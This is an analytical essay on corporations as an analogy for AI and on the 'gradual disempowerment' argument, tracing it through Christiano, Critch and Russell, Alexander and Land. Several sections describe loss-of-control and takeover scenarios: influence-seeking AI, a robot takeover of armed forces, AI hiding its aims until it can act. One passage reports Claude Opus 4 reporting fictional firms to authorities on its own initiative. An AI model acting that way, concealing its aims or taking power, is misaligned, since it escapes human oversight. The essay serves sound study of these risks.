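Leggett's conclusion depends on calling the corporate economy superintelligent, which is the weakest part of the analogy. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than human ones, minds that are better in quality, and collections of many minds. Corporations most resemble the third kind, but Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something far more powerful than any existing group.

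Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, makes the fullest case against the analogy in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A large company can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because hundreds of people can work on different parts, but strategy doesn't divide up that way. If Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

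Robert Miles (2018), in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video, shows with a simple model why more heads don't help much. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two ideas in three score between 80 and 120. A company asks everyone for an idea and uses the best. The best of two averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, but they flatten in the same way.) For *n* people, the average can't exceed

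100 + 20√(2 ln *n*)

which is only about 205 for a million people. Even this is generous, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that the boss can tell which is best. Miles's example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator took it for a mistake, and it helped to win the game. A committee would have thrown it out.

Companies are also slow to react. Miles compares them to a disk in the mail, which can carry an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. He thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control them.

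Companies do not improve quickly through evolution either. Natural selection builds up small advantages only if offspring inherit them. Biologists write this as *R* = *h*²*S*, where *R* is the gain in the next generation, *S* is how far the selected parents exceed the average, and *h*² is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit. Suppose the companies that survive a recession are 10 percent more productive than average. If businesses started by their former employees inherit a fifth of that advantage, the next generation gains only 2 percent. Founders can hire a rival's staff and copy its organization chart, but much of what made the rival successful does not carry over.

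In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains how companies can improve even if they evolve poorly. Managers plan and adjust quickly in an inner loop, while the market slowly removes companies with bad plans in an outer loop. Better computers and data help companies improve by strengthening the inner loop.

Yudkowsky's last objection is about motive. He writes that tobacco companies have sometimes acted like psychopaths toward outsiders, but they still consist of people, who might balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips too. The law also punishes those people individually, so an executive who had a rival murdered would go to prison, even though the company would get most of the benefit.

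### When software does the staff's work

Nearly all these objections rely on companies thinking and acting through people. Miles sets aside companies that use AI because including them would make the comparison circular, but those are now the companies that matter.

How far companies have replaced people with AI is harder to establish than the industry's publicity suggests. Willison (2025) quotes Doctorow's summary of the sales pitch to investors, in which a boss replaces a worker with AI, keeps half the salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him reduce his customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, but Salesforce sells such agents, so he had a reason to praise them. Management appeared harder to automate. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office that year,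 the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts. In a second trial, which the company reported in December, newer models mostly stopped the losses.

The limit on corporate intelligence has weakened most. The idea that a company is no smarter than its best strategist is reassuring only while that strategist is human, and AI has already proved theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Directors might still reject a brilliant plan because they couldn't recognize it, but they could also get used to approving plans they don't understand if those plans usually made money. The limit on speed has weakened too, since software can respond to a competitor's price cut before a regulator begins to investigate.

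Copying also gets easier, because a business can copy a trained model exactly, along with its instructions. The heritability (*h*²) of that part of the company is therefore close to 1. If one branch finds a better way to sell insurance, every other branch can adopt it the same day.

The objection that people can refuse or leak depends more than the others on how developers train the models. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that AI models carried out openly dishonest instructions far more often than human participants did. But in Anthropic's tests that year, Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported fictional companies to the authorities for serious fraud when its instructions urged it to take the initiative.

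The number of employees matters as well as their character. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a crime, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Brown & Williamson had to employ different people, but a company using AI could run a thousand copies of one model. Copies that see the same documents will tend to make the same choice, so the chance of exposure could stay near one in a thousand.

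The legal objection has weakened the least. A company that runs on software still needs a registration, a bank account and directors whom a court can punish. But nobody can jail a model, and directors may plead that they didn't know what it was doing. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if a person or organization has accepted liability, which would be much easier to check.

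In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that modern states, like corporations, are artificial agents that people built to act for them long before computers existed. An official who enforces a rule against a corporation would therefore be acting for another artificial agent. On Runciman's view, people have used one kind of machine to keep another in check, and the state, like a corporation, can replace the people in it.

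## The gradual disempowerment argument

Runciman's picture of states keeping corporations in check is less reassuring if AI does the work in both. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI took over this work in companies and governments at about the same time, people would slowly lose influence over both, and over culture too, until they could no longer get it back.

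"Gradual Disempowerment," by Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and coauthors including the machine learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud, describes how humans could lose control without anyone seizing power. Companies, officials and ordinary users adopt AI because it is useful to them, and it improves in small steps. Humans could lose control even if every AI system did exactly the job its owner gave it, so making AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent this. Most research on catastrophic AI risk instead concerns people who misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or an AI system that deceives its makers and then seizes power.

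### Six claims

The argument has six parts:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
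4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several become badly misaligned together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Kulveit gave a shorter version of it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a post from a few days after the paper came out. He says that civilization serves people, to the extent it does, mostly because they are "extremely useful" to economies and states, and because culture spreads through human minds.

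The fourth claim covers the essayists' description of corporations as slow AI. Brown & Williamson needed chemists, lawyers and advertisers to keep people smoking. A tobacco company with good AI models could work out which message would keep each smoker buying, and would need fewer employees who might object.

### Influence by choice and influence by being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence explicit alignment, as when voters remove a government, customers boycott a company, or workers strike. Their example of implicit alignment, which happens without anyone intending it, is a cup of coffee.

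Someone who lives in a rich city can buy coffee on almost any street. Farmers, agricultural scientists, truck drivers and baristas make this possible, mostly for their own benefit and without knowing the customer. They serve her because she can pay, and she can usually pay because somebody pays her to work. (The authors add that real coffee markets have plenty of faults.)

Suppose machines now grow, ship and brew the coffee, and also do the customer's job. The coffee may cost less, but she has no wage to buy it with. Unless she owns shares or the government sends her money, the coffee business has no commercial reason to serve her. She can lose access to coffee this way even though nobody decided to deprive her of it and the machines work perfectly.

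*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it. The lack of examples also makes it hard to test, and the paper's closest comparison is to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes.

Explicit alignment often depends on implicit alignment. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold. Voting is different, because an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as anyone else's. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government also needs people to pay taxes, obey laws and staff its offices, which gives it a further reason to respect the vote. A constitution could in principle survive without that need, so the argument is stronger for strikes than for elections.

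### The economy

In the United States, consumers buy about 70 percent of the economy's output, and workers receive about 60 percent of the income from producing it. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to describe a system of people producing things for other people.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. "Gradual Disempowerment" follows the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI may learn to do both, which would leave displaced workers with no better jobs to move to.

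Automation may not lower wages at first. In a simple model that "Gradual Disempowerment" adapts from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for years and then collapse before machines can do every task people do. While many tasks still need people, automation makes those tasks more valuable. Later, too many workers compete for too few of them. If this model is right, workers could infer little about their prospects from rising pay in the early years.

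Companies face several pressures to replace people with software. A company that waits for a manager to approve each purchase may lose business to one that lets software decide. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, whereas a company can copy a trained model in minutes. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay payroll taxes for their staff, but few such rules apply to software.

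Expectations add to the pressure. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays may decide against becoming a radiologist, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will then buy more AI. The CCRU would have called this a hyperstition, because believing the prediction helps make it true.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people direct $95 of every $100 an economy spends and AI systems direct the other $5. If human spending grows by 3 percent a year and AI spending by 20 percent, then after thirty years people spend about $231 and AI systems about $1,187. People are more than twice as rich but direct only 16 percent of the spending.

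Andreessen's forecast of cheap goods for everyone could come true in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss, because people would no longer decide what the economy is for. Most economic activity might go toward building computers for calculations that no human understands or cares about.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of electricity rose fivefold over the same thirty years, people whose income had grown by a factor of about 2.4 could afford less than half as much of it as before. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Some things could remain abundant, including virtual entertainment and feel-good drugs. The authors compare people in this position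 to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

Relative disempowerment doesn't have to become absolute disempowerment. A small share of a huge economy can buy a great deal if people can keep that share and the things they need don't become scarce. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose their share but doesn't estimate how likely this is.

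### The state

A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, and it needs some of them to work as soldiers, police officers, judges and clerks. Even a dictator depends on people to carry out orders. Soldiers told to fire on a crowd may refuse, especially if they have relatives in it, and if a government treats the population badly enough, its own forces may not defend it.

AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, the companies that run them may pay most of the taxes. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, who might refuse to attack their own relatives. AI models can already draft contracts, and they may one day write laws and decide cases.

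Even well-meaning governments have reasons to replace people with AI. A country that keeps people in charge of every military decision may fear a rival whose weapons react faster. An AI model can process applications all night and apply the same rules to each one. Rulers also gain control, because AI officials don't take bribes or build their own following as long as their makers can control them.

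In the milder outcome, such a state might look well run. Crime falls, public services improve and elections are held on time. But ministers ask an AI system which law to pass, have it draft the text and then ask it what the law means. A citizen who objects to a decision may need another AI system to understand the explanation. The police can predict protests and stop them before they start, so people lose their last resort against a bad government.

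The worse outcome is a state that pursues its own survival and manages people as a security risk. Its laws may be too complicated for anyone to follow without a machine, and its designers may treat human judgment as a source of error to remove.

Much of this would also help a human dictator, giving him more power than any before him. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier discussion was about AI concentrating power in a few human hands, and they add the possibility that power passes to AI systems. Their account of taxes and police gives no reason to think either outcome more likely. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would disempower nearly everyone else, but a human would still hold power, at least until he too began to rely on advice he couldn't check.

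### Culture

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat recipes, songs, religions and political beliefs as variants that compete to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all of them have needed people to keep them going.

Ideas depend on people to spread them, which limits the harm an idea can do. The Shakers, an American religious movement, forbade their members to have children. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century but have only a handful now, because they could grow only by converting people or taking in orphans. If AI systems came to create, select and pass on most of culture, a belief could keep spreading even as the people who held it died out.

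*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile or manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would then behave much like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can be easy for machines to reproduce, but people did much to spread this one because they found Sydney fascinating.

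People have their own reasons to let AI into culture. A chatbot can offer unlimited patience and affection, which are hard to get from busy friends. Societies take years to learn to protect themselves against a new medium, as they partly did with spam, and AI may produce new kinds of manipulation faster than societies can adapt. Once most people use AI to talk, learn and entertain themselves, anyone who doesn't is left out.

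*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the example of Indigenous peoples in North America to explain relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools help many Indigenous artists make and share more elaborate traditional work than before, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. Human culture might similarly flourish in a small part of a machine civilization. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand most culture, or AI systems would produce material so gripping that it overrode their judgment.

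*Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that culture raises a problem the economy doesn't, because culture shapes what people want. If most people came to prefer AI companions to human ones, a culture full of AI companions would give them what they want. The paper answers that observers can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but the paper defines alignment as satisfying what humans want, and this comparison needs a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on people's current wants.

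### Why the systems may fail together

In *Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares many of the replies he has heard to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup, because each reply relies on one system to correct another. If the economy stops serving people, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. If the state becomes unresponsive, voters with strong democratic values could replace it. Kulveit finds each reply sensible on its own, but together they fail to account for the economy, the state and culture all becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

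Kulveit and colleagues first point out that the systems can influence one another whether or not this serves human values. Legislators can restrain a company, but the company can also lobby them for protection, as the tobacco companies did. A richer and more automated industry would have more to spend on lobbying, and its AI might be better at finding officials to persuade.

Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a monthly income. The coffee customer can buy coffee again, but she now depends on the government for income, and it no longer needs her taxes. If she joins a protest, the government loses no revenue and could stop her payments. Redistribution fixes the economy only as long as the state keeps paying her, and the state faces its own pressures to depend less on people.

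The same thing happens with other repairs. A government that bans harmful AI propaganda gains power over what its citizens can read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would reduce that danger, but it would also give more weight to public opinion, which AI may be shaping.

The economy, the state and culture are more likely to all stop serving people if their failures share a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-five chance of failing in this way. If those chances were independent, all three would fail together less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If one shared cause decided all three, the chance would be 20 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is such a cause, because companies, governments and individuals all gain by replacing people with AI.

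"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't show that a repair must fail. Its redistribution example establishes that people would depend more on the state, but a state with secure courts and real elections might manage that dependence for a long time. The argument is most convincing against the claim that redistribution is a complete answer.

### Why it would be an existential catastrophe

Philosophers who study existential risk use the term for any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and extinction is the clearest case. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could qualify with or without extinction. People need land, food and energy on a large scale, so humanity might die out if civilization stopped providing them. Even if everyone lived comfortably, humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future.

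How bad the comfortable case is depends on whether the loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this precise by requiring both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. People who have handed their decisions to machines but could take them back next year are in a much better position than people who couldn't.

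*Gradual Disempowerment* expects the loss of human control to be permanent because people would also lose the means they have used to correct earlier mistakes, including strikes, elections and revolt. A single country that held back would also risk falling behind the others. The paper says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, but it holds that people can still intervene and proposes several kinds of measure. It doesn't estimate how likely the loss is.

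*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open whether present institutions are "ethical or just". A footnote explains that the paper argues only that AI threatens whatever alignment exists now. It acknowledges these institutions' failures, including human trafficking and genocide. A socialist who thinks the economy exploits coffee pickers could still accept the paper's argument, because employers who need coffee pickers at least have a reason to keep them alive.

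This neutrality has a drawback. "What humans want" covers both the customer, who wants cheap coffee, and the picker, who wants higher pay, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. A loss of power also doesn't always seem regrettable afterwards. When Kulveit announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that aristocrats had lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people now think this was bad.

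### Whimpers, slow failures and the production web

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites several forerunners. One is Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which divided the ways humanity might fail into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilization gradually loses the things people value.

Bostrom imagined digital minds that evolve much faster than people because they can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of them, whom he calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on unprofitable activities such as play. Others spend everything on growth and soon outnumber the hobbyists. If the law protected property almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Without that protection, they would die out. Bostrom described the hobbyists as outcompeted in a relative sense in the first case and in an absolute sense in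 the second, so he had drawn the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment more than twenty years earlier. However, he was writing about minds in a posthuman future and didn't explain why today's institutions serve people.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano placed the danger much closer to the present. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, at the expense of what they care about. For example, a police department could improve its statistics by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. In the second part, training produces AI systems that seek influence, because such systems tend to spread, and people eventually lose control of them.

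Christiano explained in the comments that he was describing what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its users want. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that readers were missing the story's ending, in which machines control the world's armed forces. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, and that the slow part of the story might be brief. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires neither a failure of intent alignment nor a takeover. In his post, Kulveit says that treating their argument as a retelling of Christiano's is one of the ways people avoid engaging with it.

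The argument's closest forerunner is the "production web" story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). The paper classifies dangers to society by who is responsible, and the story illustrates the case in which nobody is.

The scenario begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Soon the software replaces the managers, and a related product replaces the engineers. Companies that keep human staff can't match the prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them automate or close. Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Eventually, businesses in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing supply one another with everything they need and can run without any human input.

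For a while people do well, with cheap goods and generous severance pay. The companies' objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. Board members gradually realize they can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain of the answer, they depend on the web for basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Shutting it down would cause decades of hardship, and people can't agree on when or how to do it. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

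The story explains less about why governments let this happen. Regulators can't follow the companies' records and countries fail to coordinate, but governments still seem to want what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues' main addition is to apply the same reasoning to governments and culture. A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to stop the production web on their behalf, and citizens whose opinions come from AI may not ask it to. The idea of implicit alignment also explains why economies used to serve people fairly well, which the production web story assumes. Much of the economic argument was not new, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's essay on an ascended economy as well as Critch and Russell.

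### Replies and later research

Other researchers took up the idea quickly. Eight months after the gradual disempowerment paper appeared, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) listed gradual loss of control among six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. A version of the gradual disempowerment paper also appeared under the blunter title "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment".

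Some alignment researchers told Kulveit that gradual disempowerment can wait, because a future superintelligence on humanity's side will solve it. In *Shell Games and Flinches*, he responds by asking whom that superintelligence would obey. He argues that a powerful company or government will probably have built it, and that by then weaker AI may already have changed that institution's goals. Kulveit admits that better thinking might solve the problem, and that his argument matters most if no AI suddenly takes power first. He adds that a gradual loss of influence makes coups more likely.

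*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted technical progress and neglect how societies absorb technology. Hospitals, courts and unions can delay a new machine for years. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and social norms, but they expect competition to weaken them. Delay would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't remove an employer's reason to automate.

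*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because when researchers altered what Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

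Two of the original authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, then helped look for disempowerment in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Since they couldn't see what users did afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

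Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort the user's view of reality, occurred less than once per thousand conversations. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent the messages as written. A few later said they regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

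This is a different phenomenon from the one in the 2025 paper, and either can occur without the other. For example, a person can get bad advice from a chatbot in a country whose government still answers to its voters. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two are connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, their work will express human values less and less.

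The most relevant finding is that users rated the potentially disempowering conversations above average. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on people handing over control willingly, one convenient step at a time, and some of these users seem to have done so.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how such a habit can grow. An AI system that only gives advice gains power as its user stops questioning it, so a test before release can miss the danger even if it finds each answer harmless. Suppose a minister checks every AI briefing in her first year and one in fifty by her fifth. The software may be no more capable than when she started, but it now makes many of her decisions.

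## What the two sides took from each other

In 1994 Land predicted that capital would stop needing people, and in 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made much the same prediction as a warning. They are connected through Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2016 that Land had inspired his essay on an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite that essay twice.

Most of the other connections are harder to establish. An author who names the person who inspired him more or less settles the question. A quotation or citation shows that he knew a work, but not how much it influenced him. A resemblance proves little, because two people who start from the same facts can reach the same conclusion independently.

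### Moloch

Alexander came to Land's work through politics. In 2013 he posted a long summary of neoreactionary thought on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and later that year a long rebuttal. The next summer, in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), he asked why a society would keep doing things that everybody in it hates. Moloch is the ancient god of child sacrifice, whom the poet Allen Ginsberg had used as an image of modern civilization. Alexander uses the name for a system of incentives that nobody designed and no one can escape by acting alone.

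One of his examples comes from an earlier essay he wrote against libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1. A filter stops the waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms go without filters, then

a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars, and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars.

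An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If all 1,000 owners switch off their filters, they earn nothing, although each could have earned $700 if they had all kept them on.

In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, competitors give up something they value to get ahead, and once everyone has done it, they have lost both what they gave up and the advantage. He finds the same pattern in arms races, cancer and tax cuts meant to lure businesses from other states. He includes capitalism because a sweatshop owner who wants to pay better wages would lose his customers to cheaper rivals if he did. Land had made a similar point in "Meltdown" about owners who have to obey the rule of profit.

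Alexander thinks four things have kept these traps from destroying everything people care about: spare resources, physical limits, governments and other ways of coordinating, and the need to satisfy customers, workers and voters. His example of the last is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia, which has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the company no longer has a reason to keep the pickers happy. He expects technology to weaken all four.

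In the essay, Alexander introduces Land as the inventor of Gnon, a name Land made by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God". Gnon stands for whatever punishes societies that ignore how the world works. Land advised complying with it, for instance by no longer supporting people who couldn't survive on their own. Alexander agrees that the force exists but identifies it with Moloch, and he thinks people who submit to it will lose everything they value and then their lives.

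Alexander writes that Land has gone "99.9% of the path" to understanding the future but missed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Whatever wins the competition might therefore be brilliant and still pursue nothing of value. Alexander jokes that Land has learned several rules for summoning demons but not "the most important such principle, which is NEVER DO THAT".

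Alexander also rejects a compromise from another neoreactionary blogger, Warg Franklin, who hoped that a well-run state could isolate itself from the competition. Alexander rejects this because other, less scrupulous states would still threaten it. Alexander's own remedy is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good. He takes that idea from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier the same month.

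"Meditations on Moloch" draws less on Land than its long discussion of him suggests. Alexander had told the fish-farm story before, and he takes his pictures of the far future from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. He borrows more plainly from the neoreactionaries when he writes that a monarch stands outside all competition and could therefore act for everyone, though he adds that you might get Stalin. But even Stalin depended on police and officials obeying him, so no monarch is as far outside the competition as this argument requires.

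The blog Nintil replied that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and that 95 percent would change the outcome. In the fish farm example, suppose 95 percent selfish means that an owner counts other people's losses at a twentieth of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would leave it on if the filter cost less than $50 a month, so this much concern for others is enough to escape some traps, but not the one Alexander described.

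### The battery company

Alexander first described an ascended economy in a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future in which computer copies of human minds do the work. Readers doubted the idea, so in May 2016 he expanded it into the Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* In its opening note, Alexander says that Land "inspired" the essay. He put the word in quotation marks because "I don't want to credit him fully since I may be misinterpreting him", but he didn't want to leave Land out either.

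The essay describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it also wants something else.

| Who | What they want | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor | To improve human life through technology | A program that evolves better battery designs |
| The workers | To support their families | Robots |
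| The chief executive | A really big yacht | A superintelligent program that runs businesses |
| The shareholders | A comfortable retirement | An investment fund run by software |
| The customer, a suburban mother | To drive her child to soccer | Trucks that carry raw materials from place to place |

Replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive makes the company more profitable, so its owners have a good reason to do it. After the last two changes, the company still makes batteries, perhaps more than before, but they don't make anyone's life better.

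Alexander then supposes that the same thing has happened everywhere. Banks run by software lend to companies run by software, which sell to other companies run by software. Such an economy could dig mines, build railways and eventually reach other planets, and its growth figures would look excellent. He calls it "utterly pointless" and compares it to a strategy game in which you mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

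Land's "Meltdown" had already described profit displacing human enjoyment, which would include the chief executive's yacht. Alexander doesn't say which of Land's texts he had in mind. He added an ordinary company, a sequence of steps and a commercial reason for the early ones, so readers can see exactly where people drop out of the process.

He thought primitive versions might already exist. The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain with no managers, whose members voted on how to invest its money. Less than three weeks after the essay came out, somebody exploited a flaw in the fund's code and took about $50 million in digital currency. The software was supposed to run without anybody in charge, but Ethereum's developers and most of its users then overruled it by agreeing to change the record and give the money back.

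Alexander raises the best objection to his own story, which is that every company ought to serve some human want, however indirectly. The first companies must have sold things to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. The same reasoning applies to investors, whose money must originally have come from a person. He concludes that people would disappear from the economy only by accident. A few companies might happen to buy and sell only among themselves. Or a hundred companies might stand between a mine and a shopper, each serving the next slightly badly, so that the mine ended up serving nobody.

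A small accident of this kind had already happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a book about fly genetics. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The book passed $20 million before anyone intervened. The programs kept raising the price even though no customer would pay it, but a person could stop them as soon as he noticed.

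A reader named Graeme objected in the comments that nobody can replace the consumer, because there are seven billion of us. Even if AI made nearly everyone obsolete, he argued, a few million people who owned the first AIs would be exceptionally rich and would still want things. That's a fair reply to the claim that an economy would lose all its human customers, but it is less comforting for people outside those few million.

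Alexander would still worry about an economy that kept its human customers. Governments and charities might give every citizen some shares, which he thinks would be a really good outcome, at least for a time. But regulating a superintelligent company would be the same problem as controlling an AI. Human managers already look for loopholes in laws that cost them money, and a superintelligent company would always find one. It might even kill its shareholders, since it would be instructed to maximize shareholder value but not to keep shareholders alive.

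Near the end he writes, "I don't think the future will be like this." He expected a superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone had time to build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his guess at what would happen if AI improved gradually, as Hanson assumed, but without Hanson's copies of human minds. Companies have since built an enormous business on AI systems that improved gradually over several years, so his scenario looks more relevant now than he expected.

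### What the citations cover

Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2016 essay for the idea that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. In their survey of earlier work, they also cite it for the idea that groups of automated companies could form self-sufficient parts of the economy. They mention this as one way to reach what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", where civilization keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. Neither idea concerns the most original parts of the paper, which are about governments and about institutions that serve people because the institutions need them.

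"Meditations on Moloch" is closer to the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment", but the paper doesn't cite it, nor does it cite Land, Marx, Stross or Chiang. The two texts are most alike in their coffee examples. Alexander used a coffee plantation in 2014 to explain why businesses look after people they need, and Kulveit and colleagues used a cup of coffee for the same purpose in 2025. They may have remembered his example, but coffee is also an obvious choice for anyone who wants a familiar product with a long supply chain, so the similarity doesn't show that they borrowed it.

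Kulveit and colleagues could have met the ideas in several other works they cite, including Bostrom's 2002 paper and Critch and Russell's production web. The charge that corporations already work against human interests came from Leggett, so the paper could discuss it without drawing on Stross or Chiang. It also quotes a 2024 article on the history of states, published in an international relations journal. In that article, Morgan MacInnes and coauthors make the same point as Alexander's multipolar trap, writing that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

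Without the two references to Alexander, the paper would lose an illustration and a forerunner, but every step of its argument would still stand.

### What Land took from writers on AI risk

Land also borrowed from the other side, fairly openly. The short reference list of "Meltdown" includes *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build things atom by atom. Land quotes Drexler's phrase "the greatest technological breakthrough in history" and objects only that history wouldn't survive it. He also adapts Drexler's warning about grey goo, making the goo produce intelligence as it spreads.

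Drexler also warned in his 1986 book that a state with advanced AI and self-copying machines could discard its people, whom states had always needed as workers. Land had read the book but doesn't mention this warning in "Meltdown". Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument about governments, but they don't cite Drexler, so this is again only a resemblance.

The mathematician I. J. Good is a less certain source for Land. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The long-range runaway in "Circuitries" works in much the same way. But Land could have taken the idea from cybernetics, and although he used Good's phrase on his blog in the 2010s, it was by then standard in writing about superintelligence.

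Land anticipated one concern of AI safety research. "Meltdown" predicts that people will keep AI as a slave, with obedience built into its memory, and that it therefore "has to be cunning from the start". AI safety researchers later spent years on the danger that a model might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. Nothing suggests that they got the idea from him, and both could have drawn on the many treacherous computers in science fiction.

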